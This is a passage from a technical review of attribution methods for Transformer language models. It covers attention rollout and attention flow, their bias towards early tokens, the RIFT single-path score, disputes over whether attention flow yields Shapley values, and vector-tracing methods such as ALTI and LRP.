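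Biccari and colleagues measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the two rows that differ most. It is 0 if all rows are the same and 1 if two rows give weight to no common token. For the rows for b and c in the three-token network, the same half-sum is 0.6 in each layer but only 0.36 in the rollout. When the coefficient is small, every row is close to the average row, so a token's score hardly depends on which output position we read.

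Biccari and colleagues measured how fast this happens in Transformers trained to predict people's ages from 72 blood measurements and similar variables, with one token per variable. They averaged the rollout matrices over the test set. The coefficient was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 layers and 0.0000015 with 20 layers, while prediction accuracy stayed about the same.

The coefficient fell by about half with each added layer, as it would if all readers in a layer had the same attention weights and their rows differed only because of the residual half. Much of the convergence therefore seems to come from the equal split between attention and the residual connection. If the residual connection had four fifths of the weight, the same calculation would give about 0.01 after 20 layers instead of about 0.000001.

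Even after the rows converge, training affects which variables score highly. The common row was clearly uneven in the trained networks but nearly uniform in untrained ones. Biccari and colleagues compared the rankings with scores that approximate SHAP values. On average, the two rankings shared 50 to 78% of their six highest-ranked variables, when chance would give about 8%, but the correlation over all 72 variables was close to zero. These results come from a single group of patients and three training runs per depth. Biccari and colleagues treat rollout as a description of how attention spreads through the layers, and explicitly not as a causal or faithful account of the prediction.

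In a decoder, the first token attends only to itself, so the common row must be that token's row. Abnar and Zuidema had already warned that both of their methods would favour early tokens in decoders.

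## Why summed paths favour early tokens in language models

In a decoder, information can only move forward through the text, so an early token has many more routes through the attention graph to the last position than a late one. This imbalance doesn't arise in an encoder, where every token has the same number of routes to a given output. Rollout and attention flow both combine all of a token's routes, so in decoders they tend to rank tokens by position, as Abnar and Zuidema warned.

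### Counting the routes

A route leads from position $s$ at the input to position $t$ after $L$ layers. At each layer it either stays where it is or moves to a later position, so a route is one way of dividing the $t-s$ steps forward among the layers. The number of routes is

$$N(s,t) = \binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}$$

The last position has only one route to itself. In a model with 28 layers, the token just before it has 28 routes, one for each layer at which the move can happen. A token 100 positions back has about $3 \times 10^{27}$. The excess comes entirely from routes with several moves, because every earlier token has 28 single-move routes, however far back it is. With two moves, the token 100 positions back has 37,422 routes and the neighbouring token has none.

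In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) treat the attention weights as fixed and prove that the sensitivity of the final vector at the last position to an input token is at most a constant times the sum over the token's weighted routes. This is an upper limit, so having many routes allows a token more influence but does not ensure it.

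To see the effect of the number of routes alone, suppose every edge in the two-layer network with tokens a, b and c has weight 1. The tokens have three, two and one routes to c, respectively. Routes from the same token share no edges, so attention flow gives scores of 3, 2 and 1, and rollout gives the same scores. Any score based on a single route is the same for all three tokens, because every route consists of two edges of weight 1. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) proves the general result that, with equal weights and at least two layers, attention flow is proportional to $t-s+1$ and rollout is proportional to $N(s,t)$.

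Real attention weights are unequal, and each position's weights sum to 1, but attention flow still favours early tokens for a different reason. Flow from token $s$ has to enter the final node through the last layer's edges from positions $s$ to $t$, so it can't exceed the sum of their weights. Moving $s$ one position earlier adds another weight to this sum. Jin and colleagues found that in Qwen3-1.7B the flow equals the sum exactly. A token's score in that model is therefore the sum of the last-layer weights from its position to the end of the prompt, which never falls towards the start, and the attention weights in the other 27 layers don't affect it.

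A token's rollout score is the probability that a random walk down through the layers ends at that token. The walk starts at the last position and picks each next position with probabilities equal to the edge weights. Each step leads to the same position or an earlier one, so a walk that reaches the first position stays there. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without residual connections and with bounded weight matrices, the first token's rollout score approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. This also happens, but more slowly, when each position can read only a fixed number of recent positions.

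Many models also favour nearby tokens through their position encodings. Wu and colleagues show that if attention within a layer falls off as $e^{-md}$ with distance $d$, the rollout is, up to constant factors, the number of routes times $e^{-md}$. This product is largest at a distance of about $(L-1)/(e^m-1)$. For 28 layers and $m = 0.5$, the peak is about 42 tokens back, and adding layers moves it further back.

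### The path of least resistance

Jin and colleagues propose scoring a token by its single best route. They treat each edge as an electrical resistor whose resistance is 1 divided by its weight. Resistances along a route add up, and the score, called RIFT, is 1 divided by the smallest total:

$$\mathrm{RIFT}(s) = \Big(\min_{P} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1}{c_\ell}\Big)^{-1}$$

Here $P$ runs over the routes from $s$ to $t$, and $c_\ell$ is the weight of the route's edge in layer $\ell$, including the equal split between attention and the residual connection. A single weak edge can make a route much worse, since a weight of 0.01 adds 100 to the total.

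In the three-token network with its original weights, the best route for a goes through b. Its resistance is $1/0.4 + 1/0.35 = 5.36$, so a scores 0.187. The best route for b stays at b and then moves to c, with a resistance of $1/0.6 + 1/0.35 = 4.52$ and a score of 0.221. The route from c has a resistance of $1/0.6 + 1/0.6 = 3.33$ and a score of 0.300.

Simpler scores avoid summing over routes. The widest-path score rates each route by its smallest edge weight and keeps the highest rating. Another score ignores routes and takes the largest attention weight from the last position to the token in any layer.

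| Token | Rollout | Attention flow | RIFT | Widest path | Largest attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.187 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| b | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.221 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| c | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The widest path gives a and b the same score because the edge from b to c is the narrowest on both of their best routes. The largest attention weight puts b far ahead because it leaves out the residual connection, which carries most of the information c keeps about itself. The example is too small to show the position bias of attention flow, and we would need an intervention to determine which ranking is right.

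### A test with replaced tokens

Jin and colleagues tested the scores on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Llama-3.2-3B. Most of the prompts were artificial lookups. In the single-hop task, the prompt contains records such as "river: M" and unrelated prose, and the model must give the letter for one key. In the two-hop task, the key leads to a word and the word leads to a letter. In the first-value task, each key appears twice with different letters, and the model must give the first. The other prompts were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs that had one-word answers.

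They chose 12 tokens in each prompt, some from the records or sentences that the answer depends on and some from elsewhere. They replaced each token with a random one of the same kind, such as another letter or another key, and measured how much the model's preference for the answer changed. They did this twice for each token and averaged the sizes of the two changes. For each prompt, they computed Spearman's correlation between these averages and each score over the 12 tokens, then averaged the correlations over prompts.

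The team had expected the best measure to be effective resistance, which lets current spread over all routes at once, but the single path worked better on exploratory prompts. They therefore fixed their code and decision rule before testing RIFT on 576 new prompts, in nine sets of 64. RIFT's correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 across the sets. The correlations for the three baselines (rollout, attention flow and closeness to the end of the prompt) never exceeded 0.37.

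| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Rollout | Attention flow | Closeness to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 283 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Two-hop | 34 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| First-value | 131 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia | 128 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 |

Closeness did well only on the two-hop task, where the unrelated prose came first and the relevant records stood right before the question.

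The effect of replacing a token depends on which random token goes in, so these correlations are stronger than they may look. The effects of two different replacements correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71, while RIFT's predictions correlated with the effect of a single replacement at 0.48 to 0.63. RIFT took at most 3.4 milliseconds per prompt, whereas replacing every token in a Wikipedia prompt took 4 to 11 seconds.

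Attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts. The bias was weaker in Llama, where the correlation between attention flow and closeness to the end was −0.67 to −0.55. The same correlation for rollout ranged from −0.91 to −0.54 across all nine sets. In the two smaller Qwen3 models, rollout favoured late tokens when computed over only the first two layers (a correlation of 0.59), but early tokens when computed over all 28 (−0.66).

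Much of RIFT's success comes from finding the relevant records. On the artificial prompts, marking every token in those records would give a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's. Among the remaining tokens, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33, though the effects there were small and noisy. The Wikipedia results are more impressive. RIFT ranked the answer word first in 115 of 128 prompts and did better than a baseline that marks the answer and any words in its sentence that also occur in the question.

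The prompts had at most 307 tokens, the models had at most 4 billion parameters, and every answer was a single token. The Wikipedia set included only questions that the models answered correctly. Longer prompts and deeper models have even more routes, so summed paths may well be more biased there, but RIFT might also be less accurate. A lookup depends on a few words that the model can copy, whereas a text's tone might influence an answer through many weak routes, and a score based on the best route could miss that influence.

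### Summing or weighting

RIFT uses one route, while rollout sums over routes, and the two methods also combine the edges along a route differently. Jin and colleagues also tested the route with the largest product of weights, which is the largest single term in rollout's sum, so the effects of these two differences can be separated. The table gives approximate ranges of correlations with the replacement effects over the nine sets, some of them calculated from the reported differences between methods.

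| Rule along a route | Best route only | All routes |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the weights | 0.44 to 0.64 | 0.03 to 0.37 (rollout) |
| Take the narrowest edge | 0.48 to 0.63 (widest path) | −0.12 to 0.19 (attention flow) |
| Add the resistances | 0.52 to 0.68 (RIFT) | −0.14 to 0.14 (effective resistance) |

All six scores start from the same edge weights, and whether a score uses one route or all routes matters far more than the rule it applies along a route. The widest path was statistically tied with RIFT in four of the nine sets and trailed it by 0.04 to 0.06 in the others. Even the largest attention weight had a correlation of about 0.38 to 0.60 and beat all three baselines in every set. The single-route scores were compared with each other only after the planned test, so small differences between them are less reliable.

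The largest attention weight comes so close because most of the best routes are simple. In 94 to 100% of prompts, the best route for the token that holds the answer moved only once. It stayed at the token's own position up to some layer, then moved to the last position and stayed there. On the artificial tasks, the move usually happened at layer 20 of 28 in the two smaller Qwen3 models. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model reads the answer at this layer, but they did not test this by intervening on the layer.

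### Correcting flow for position

One could keep the sum and correct it for position. Abnar and Zuidema suggested normalising by the positions a token can read. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) requires a corrected flow to be position-independent, so that if every attention weight equals $c$, every token scores $c$. With equal weights the flow is $c(t-s+1)$, so dividing it by $t-s+1$ meets the requirement. The divisor printed in the paper fails it, because the token's own position cancels out, leaving the same divisor for every token. Metzger and colleagues still observed a heavy bias towards the first token in GPT-2 and DialogPT.

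Even the right divisor would probably overcorrect in a real model. In Qwen3-1.7B, where the flow equals a sum of last-layer weights, the residual connection contributes at least 0.5 to that sum and the total can't exceed 1, so every earlier token's flow lies between 0.5 and 1. After division, a token 10 positions back scores between 0.045 and 0.091, while a token 100 positions back scores less than 0.01. The correction would mostly replace a bias towards early tokens with a bias towards late ones. Jin and colleagues tested only the uncorrected versions of rollout and flow, so their results don't show how well a better correction would work.

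### Position bias in the models themselves

Summed paths can be right to favour early tokens if the model relies on them more. Barbero and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 either a zero followed by many ones and asked for the first digit, or many ones followed by a zero and asked for the last. It found the first digit much more easily, and began to get the last digit wrong when the sequence reached about 300 digits. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find a matching item among eight. The networks were more accurate when the match came early, even though it was equally likely at every position in training, and the difference was larger in deeper networks.

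Residual connections add a second bias, towards the end of the text. An untrained decoder spreads its attention almost evenly over the positions it can read. In the three-token network, even attention gives rollout scores of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 without residual connections. With an equal split between attention and the residual connection, the scores are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44, so the middle token scores lowest. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives this U-shaped profile for any depth. In an untrained Qwen2-0.5B model with 24 layers, the predicted profile had a rank correlation of 0.99 with measured gradients. After training, the profile averaged over 200 texts was still U-shaped, and the ratio of its highest point to its lowest had grown from about 100 to about 1,000.

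Herasimchyk and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for summed paths. They compared rollout with gradients in ten trained decoders on three collections of text. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one profile's weight has to move on average to match the other, as a share of the text's length. The mean distance was 0.62 for rollout without residual connections and 0.60 with the equal split. With measured residual shares, it fell to 0.09, or about 23 positions in a text of 256 tokens. The distance from blank-out was similar, at 0.10.

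### Average influence and influence in one prompt

Rollout can match measured influence in one study and do poorly in the other partly because the two studies tested different things. Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged influence at each position over about 1,000 texts, whereas Jin and colleagues ranked tokens within a single prompt. Suppose one token decides the answer in every prompt and is equally likely to be at any position. The average influence is then the same at all positions, so a method that gives every token the same score matches it perfectly but can't identify the deciding token.

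Something close to this happens in five of the ten decoders. Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the text's content from these models' attention weights and kept only the effects of position, so the averaged rollout they compared with the measurements contains no information about which words appear where. Its distance from measured influence was still only 0.02 to 0.15 on one of the collections. A score like this can describe a model's general position bias, but it can't distinguish "Rackers" from an unimportant word in the same place. In Jin and colleagues' prompts, position had little to do with the replacement effects, so knowing the general bias would have helped very little.

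The studies also used different versions of rollout, but both tested an equal split between attention and the residual connection, and rollout did poorly with it in both. In a model with 28 layers, that split makes the random walk choose attention 14 times on average. With an attention share of 5%, the average would be 1.4. All earlier tokens have the same number of routes with one move, so a small attention share removes much of the advantage that early tokens get from the number of routes. It also brings rollout closer to the simple routes that RIFT usually selects.

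It is unclear how much this would improve the ranking within a prompt. Modarressi and colleagues found that measured residual shares helped rollout in BERT-base but still left it far from matching gradient-based scores. The results also depend on the measure used for comparison. When Jin and colleagues compared the scores with gradients instead of replacement effects, rollout matched or beat RIFT in two of the instruction-tuned Qwen3 sets. Running rollout with measured residual shares on their prompts would show how much of its poor performance comes from the equal split and how much from adding up the routes.

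## Whether attention flow is a Shapley value

Exact Shapley values take a great deal of computation, whereas attention flow needs only the attention weights from a single run. If the two were the same, attention flow would provide the guarantees of the Shapley value with far less computation. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that they are the same for a suitable payoff function, and recommend attention flow partly for this reason. Their argument works for the payoff they choose, but any list of numbers can be made into Shapley values with a payoff of that kind.

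### The proof

The players are tokens in the same layer, such as the input tokens. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky solve the maximum flow problem once, with every player available, and record each player's outflow $o_i$, the total flow that leaves its node. The payoff of a coalition (a subset of the players) is the part of this flow that passes through its members. Since they never solve the flow again, blocking one player removes exactly its own outflow and leaves the other outflows as they were. Player $i$ therefore adds the same amount to every coalition $S$ it could join:

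$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = o_i$$

The Shapley value is an average of these differences, so it is also $o_i$. The players must come from the same layer because flow that passed through two players in different layers would be counted twice, so the outflows would add up to more than the total flow.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also argue that attention weights can't be Shapley values, whatever the players and payoff, unless all players receive equal attention. To satisfy efficiency, they take the payoff to be the sum of the attention weights and a player's score to be the attention it receives. They assume that when a player is absent, the others redistribute the attention they would have given it. A player that attends to others then adds only its own weights to a coalition, and these sum to 1. Every such player therefore has a Shapley value of 1, even if some receive more attention than others.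 An input token attends to nothing, so it adds nothing and has a Shapley value of 0, even if it receives a lot of attention. Both results contradict the assumption that a player's score is the attention it receives. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say a simple extension of this argument also rules out rollout.

To compare a token's Shapley value with its leave-one-out score, they split the Shapley value into two parts. The orders in which the token comes last contribute $1/n$ of its leave-one-out score, and the other orders contribute the rest of the Shapley value. They conclude that the Shapley value and the leave-one-out score can't be equal if the other orders contribute anything.

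### Any list of scores qualifies

Take any numbers $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and let the payoff of a coalition be the sum of its members' numbers:

$$v(S) = \sum_{j \in S} s_j$$

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = s_i \ \text{ for every } S, \ \text{ so } \ \phi_i = s_i$$

The flow proof sets $s_i = o_i$ in the payoff. But $s_i$ could equally be a rollout score or the number of letters in the word, which would give "superb" a Shapley value of 6.

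The argument that attention weights cannot be Shapley values fails. It relies on redistributing an absent player's attention, but efficiency requires only that the players' values sum to the payoff of the full set. The proof for attention flow keeps every outflow fixed when a player is absent. If we treat attention weights the same way, they qualify as Shapley values as easily as attention flow does.

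The argument about leave-one-out fails too. When the payoff is a sum of fixed numbers, the orders in which a token does not come last contribute $(n-1)/n$ of $s_i$ and the other orders contribute the rest, so the Shapley value equals the leave-one-out score. The flow proof uses such a payoff, which is therefore a counterexample to the claim about leave-one-out. The two scores do differ for many payoffs based on a model's output, as they did for "superb" and "delightful".

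Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, repeat that attention weights provably cannot be Shapley values. Yet one of their payoffs sums the attention from the classification token to the members of a coalition, either raw or weighted by gradients. They observe that the resulting Shapley values are just a scaled version of the numbers they started with.

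Kumar and colleagues give another example of how little the axioms guarantee without a meaningful payoff. If the payoff is zero for every set of features except the full set, all features get the same Shapley value, whatever values the features themselves take.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that their result holds only when the payoff is the total flow, which they describe as "reflective of model confidence but not of the prediction correctness". Even the link to confidence is doubtful, because when all the tokens send flow to a single output position, the total is always exactly 1, however confident the prediction is. It can't exceed 1 because the weights on the edges into the output sum to 1, and it can reach 1 because rollout divides a total of 1 among the routes without exceeding any edge's weight.

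This also limits what we can conclude from the axioms. If a token has some flow in one layer and none in the next, the null player condition shows only that the token adds no flow in the later layer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest it shows that the model has already extracted all the token's information about the answer, but we would have to intervene on the model to know whether it still uses the token in the later layer.

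### Many ways to divide the same flow

The proof also requires well-defined outflows. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht point out that a maximum flow problem can have many solutions with the same total flow but different outflows.

This happens in the three-token network from the discussion of rollout. Suppose a, b and c can all send flow, and the output is again at c. The three edges into the output have capacities of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60, and all must be full to reach the total of 1.0. The middle node at b must pass on 0.35. It can receive up to 0.4 from a and 0.6 from b, so either token could supply the full 0.35. The middle node at c must pass on 0.60 and can receive up to 0.1 from a, 0.3 from b and 0.6 from c.

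Token b can therefore supply any amount from 0, with 0.40 coming from a and 0.60 from c, to 0.65, with 0.05 from a and 0.30 from c. The rollout scores of 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36 are also a solution. If the solver returned them, the flow proof would apply to the same scores that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say cannot be Shapley values.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht checked how often this matters by building each attention graph twice, the second time with the source and target swapped and every edge reversed. The two versions describe the same problem and gave the same total flow, but the individual flows differed for every combination of text length and number of layers tested, and the token scores differed for every sentence tested. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht conclude that the scores cannot be Shapley values, since Shapley values are unique. Strictly, each solution defines its own payoff, which has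 unique Shapley values, but that payoff depends on which solution the software returns.

Attention flow does not have this problem when it is computed one token at a time, as Abnar and Zuidema do, because each score is then the size of a maximum flow, and that size is always unique. Metzger and colleagues use these separate flows and define a coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. They prove that the flows are Shapley values for this payoff and call the result trivial. In the three-token network, the full set of tokens would have a payoff of 1.75, although at most 1.0 can reach the output.

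### Solving the flow again for each coalition

Metzger and colleagues also object to the premise that players in the same layer don't affect one another. Two tokens can compete for capacity in higher layers even if no edge connects them. In their example, a position attends to each of two tokens with a weight of 0.5 but receives a weight of only 0.5. Either token alone can send 0.5 through that position, and both together can send no more. A single solution may assign the whole 0.5 to one token, although the two are interchangeable and should by symmetry get 0.25 each.

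To take this competition into account, we can define a coalition's payoff as the maximum flow when only its members can send any. This means solving the problem again for each coalition. In the three-token network, the payoffs are:

| Tokens that can send flow | Maximum flow | Sum of separate flows |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| b | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| c | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| a and b | 0.80 | 1.15 |
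| a and c | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| b and c | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| a, b and c | 1.00 | 1.75 |

Token b adds 0.65 when it comes first, which happens in two of the six orders. It adds 0.30 when only a comes before it, 0.35 when only c does, and nothing in the two orders where it comes last, because a and c alone can fill the output. The average is 1.95/6 = 0.325. The same calculation gives 0.275 for a and 0.400 for c. These Shapley values sum to 1. Token c has the largest Shapley value, whereas b has the largest separate flow.

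The payoffs also explain the range of outflows that b could have in a single solution. The largest, 0.65, is what b can send alone, and the smallest, 0, is its leave-one-out score in this game. Adding the tokens in any order produces one of the possible solutions, such as 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 for the order a, b, c. The Shapley value averages the solutions for all six orders, so it is a principled way to choose among them.

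However, an exact calculation now requires computing a maximum flow for every subset of tokens, which removes the advantage that attracted Ethayarajh and Jurafsky to attention flow. These Shapley values describe how tokens compete within the attention graph, but they still don't involve the model's prediction.

### A barrier that makes the solution unique

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht instead choose one solution by adding a penalty to the problem. Let $f_e$ be the flow on edge $e$, $u_e$ its capacity and $F(f)$ the total flow. Their method, Generalized Attention Flow, minimises

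$$-F(f) - \mu \sum_e \big[\log f_e + \log(u_e - f_e)\big]$$

subject to the usual balance of inflow and outflow. The penalty, called a log barrier, grows without limit as an edge becomes empty or full, so the flow spreads out instead of leaving some edges unused. For any positive $\mu$, the problem is strictly convex and has exactly one solution. With $m$ edges, a $\mu$ of at most $\varepsilon/(2m)$ keeps the total within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum.

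In the three-token network, a very small $\mu$ gives scores of about 0.266, 0.359 and 0.375. This assumes that each edge feeding a token has a capacity of 3, the number of tokens, as Azarkhalili and Libbrecht specify. If we leave those edges out of the barrier penalty, the same attention weights give scores of 0.254, 0.369 and 0.377. So the barrier makes the scores unique, but they depend partly on how we set up the problem. They also differ from the Shapley values we get by solving the flow again for each coalition, which are 0.275, 0.325 and 0.400.

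Azarkhalili and Libbrecht prove that the new scores are Shapley values, but they use the same payoff as before, the sum of the members' outflows in one fixed solution. The barrier determines which numbers go into that sum, but the objection remains that any numbers would qualify as Shapley values under this payoff.

### Capacities from gradients

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also change the capacities, which has more effect on how well the scores work. They compare three versions, all averaged over heads:

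- AF uses the attention weights themselves.
- GF uses the gradient of the model's output with respect to each attention weight, with negative values set to zero.
- AGF multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and again sets negative values to zero.

For example, if a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of 0.2, its edge in AGF has a capacity of 0.1. If the gradient is −0.2, the capacity is set to 0, which discards attention that counts against the output. Since the gradients are for one output, the scores now depend on which output is being explained. Eggen and colleagues, who also multiply weights by gradients, justify the product as a first-order estimate of how much each attention weight contributes to the output.

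The masking test described earlier, in which a larger drop in the predicted class's probability is better, gave these results for BERT classifiers:

| Dataset | AF | GF | AGF | Best of 13 other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.371 | 0.412 | 0.427 | 0.405 |
| IMDb | 0.313 | 0.491 | 0.498 | 0.371 |
| Yelp | 0.398 | 0.396 | 0.429 | 0.443 |
| Amazon | 0.388 | 0.421 | 0.439 | 0.434 |
| AG News | 0.352 | 0.366 | 0.398 | 0.396 |

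AGF came first on every dataset except Yelp, but its lead was tiny on Amazon and AG News. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht suggest that slang and typing errors caused the weaker result on Yelp, though they did not test this. When they masked the lowest-scoring tokens first, which should change the prediction as little as possible, AGF again did best on the same four datasets. On IMDb, AGF's average drop was 0.014, compared with 0.061 for AF.

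The theorem applies to all three versions, yet their results on IMDb range from 0.313 to 0.498. Whether a score is a Shapley value for this kind of payoff therefore does not predict how well it will do in the test. Most of the improvement over AF seems to come from the gradients. Computing a flow may also help, since AGF beat AttGrads, an earlier method that uses attention gradients without a flow, on all five datasets. But the two methods may differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the flow.

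Eggen and colleagues compared attention scores without computing flow. They masked the highest-scoring tokens in film-review sentences of at most 15 tokens and measured the average drop in a BERT classifier's output. The drop was 0.074 for random scores, 0.132 for attention from the classification token and 0.209 for the same attention weighted by gradients. Shapley values computed from the model's own output reached 0.215, which is not clearly better than 0.209 given the uncertainty in the figures. Each set of attention scores is the Shapley values of a payoff that adds up those scores, so the Shapley axioms can't explain why the gradient-weighted scores did so much better than attention alone.

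Gradient-weighted attention needs one forward and one backward pass, and adding a flow makes it much slower. For the sentence "although this dog is not cute, it is very smart", Azarkhalili and Libbrecht report 2.31 seconds for AGF, 2.34 seconds for KernelSHAP, and 0.12 seconds for reading off the attention weights.

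## Tracing contributions instead of weights

Rollout and attention flow follow attention weights from layer to layer but ignore the vectors that positions pass on. Several later methods follow these vectors by running the model once, recording every attention weight and treating the weights as constants. Each attention block's output is then the sum of the residual vector and one contribution per head and position. The rescaling around each block divides by a number computed from the whole vector, and most of these methods hold that number constant too. The methods either count a feed-forward block's output as another term in the sum or leave it out.

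We still have to decide how much each part matters to the sum, and how to combine the answers over many layers.

### How much a part adds to the sum

Ferrando and colleagues, who objected to measuring contributions by length alone, call their method ALTI. Suppose the vector $y$ at some position is the sum $z_1 + \dots + z_m$ of the parts from the positions it reads. The score of part $j$ is

$$c_j = \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}, \qquad p_j = \max\big(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_j \rVert_1\big)$$

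where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The vector $y - z_j$ is what would be left without part $j$, so $p_j$ is the amount by which the sum would shrink. ALTI's edge score is therefore a leave-one-out score inside a single layer, with the length of the sum as its payoff and negative values set to zero.

The three contributions from the earlier example, (0, 0.08), (0.30, 0) and (−0.10, 0), add up to (0.20, 0.08), which has a length of 0.28 on this measure. Without the second contribution the length would be 0.18, so $p_2$ is 0.10. Without the first it would be 0.20, so $p_1$ is 0.08. Without the third the sum would be longer, so $p_3$ is 0.

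| Position | Attention weight | Share of summed length | Contribution weight | ALTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 1.29 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.21 | −0.43 | 0 |

The second position scores lower than one might expect because its contribution exceeds the sum, and ALTI lowers the score for the excess. The third position, which cancelled a third of the second position's contribution, scores zero.

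ALTI puts these scores into one matrix per layer and multiplies the matrices, as rollout does. Ferrando and colleagues tested it by deleting up to half of each text, starting with the highest-scoring tokens, and averaging the drop in the probability of the predicted class. For BERT on film-review sentences, the drop was 0.317 for ALTI, 0.074 for rollout and 0.223 for the best gradient method. On the longer IMDb reviews, the figures were 0.308, 0.090 and 0.214. They also compared measuring contributions by length and by proximity, using Euclidean distance for both. On film-review sentences, the drop was only 0.134 for length, compared with 0.300 for proximity. So what goes into the matrices again made a large difference, even between two measures that both use the full vectors.

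ALTI's scores were also more similar than those of gradient methods across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. This result is harder to interpret, because two networks can make the same prediction by relying on different words.

### Keeping only the strong edges

Multiplying matrices gives one number per token but doesn't show how the information got there. Ferrando and Voita use the same proximity score to trace the routes. They start at the last position's final vector, score each part that went into it, keep the parts whose share exceeds a threshold such as 0.04, and repeat from the places those parts came from. They score each head's contributions separately but each feed-forward block as a single part, which tends to give feed-forward blocks higher scores than individual heads.

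The shares at any point sum to 1, so at most 24 can exceed 0.04. If a text's tone reached the output in small amounts from a hundred words, a graph with this threshold could omit all of those words.

The method requires one run of the model and some arithmetic on the stored vectors. The usual alternative, patching, replaces an internal quantity with its value from a different prompt and requires a run for every replacement. On 50 sentences of the "Mary and John" kind, Ferrando and Voita extracted the routes in 5 seconds, while an automated search based on patching took 8 minutes.

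Patching also depends on the choice of the other prompt, which can affect the result. In one well-studied task, GPT-2 has to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Earlier researchers had compared these prompts with ones whose first year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita found nearly the same heads active in both, which makes sense because the model still has to avoid answering 00. The heads that compare years became less important only when the first year ended in 00. Ferrando and Voita conclude that patching is fragile, but they also had to compare prompts, because a flow graph by itself doesn't separate the heads that compare years from those active in every sentence. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both methods on multilingual models, likewise reports that flow routes tend to give larger circuits with more generic components.

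Researchers still have to intervene on the model to check that it needs the traced routes. *Harmonic Circuit* (Yu and Xia, 2026) did this for two models that write music as text, using the task of naming the chord that resolves a progression. The selected routes contained fewer than 6% of the edges between tokens, and setting the attention weights on those edges to zero removed most of the models' ability to name the chord. Cutting the same number of random edges changed almost nothing. But random edges are an easy comparison, because most edges in a Transformer carry very little. Cutting the edges with the largest attention weights would have been a better test of whether tracing the vectors helped.

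### Evidence for one answer

The scores that ALTI and flow routes give to inputs don't depend on which answer we ask about. In a test in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, flow routes gave a name in the prompt 7.2% of the credit both for predicting that name and for predicting a different one.

Chefer and colleagues make rollout specific to one output by replacing the attention weights in layer $\ell$ with

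$$\bar{A}_\ell = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \big(\nabla A^h_\ell \odot R^h_\ell\big)^+$$

and multiplying the layers as before. Here $\nabla A^h_\ell$ holds the gradients of the chosen output with respect to head $h$'s attention weights, and $R^h_\ell$ holds the weights' relevance, the share of the output that a backward pass assigns to each of them. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry, and the plus sign sets negative results to zero. A head whose output makes no difference to the chosen answer has gradients near zero, so it no longer counts as much as an informative one.

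In the earlier review with both "superb" and "tedious", we would now expect "superb" to score high for the positive verdict and "tedious" to score high for the negative one. Because the method discards negative values, the scores for the positive verdict can't show that "tedious" counted against it. To find that out, we have to run the method again for the negative verdict.

### Relevance that adds up to the output

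Signed scores are possible with layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, the kind of backward pass from which Chefer and colleagues take $R$. It starts with the output, a single number, and divides it among the quantities that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the input tokens. The total should stay the same at every step:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(\ell-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(\ell)}$$

In a linear layer, each input gets relevance in proportion to what it added to the output. This works badly when large parts nearly cancel. If a sum of 1 consists of 1,000 and −999, the two parts get 1,000 and −999 times the sum's relevance, and further layers can magnify these values. Chefer and colleagues show that residual connections can make relevances grow this way, and they add a normalisation step to prevent it.

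Attention needs rules of its own because it multiplies weights by value vectors, both of which depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proposes a version called CP-LRP, which holds the weights constant and sends all the relevance to the value vectors. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, instead send half to the weights and half to the value vectors. The weights' half then passes back through the softmax. If $z_i$ is the scaled match between the query and the key at position $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the resulting weight, the rule is

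$$R_{z_i} = z_i\Big(R_{\alpha_i} - \alpha_i \sum_j R_{\alpha_j}\Big)$$

Half of each match's relevance then goes to the query and half to the key, so AttnLRP assigns some credit for choosing where to read. It also loses some relevance at this step. The softmax produces equal weights even when every match is zero, and Achtibat and colleagues assign a portion of the relevance to this default behaviour instead of to any input. They count that portion as preserved, but the tokens' scores no longer add up to the output.

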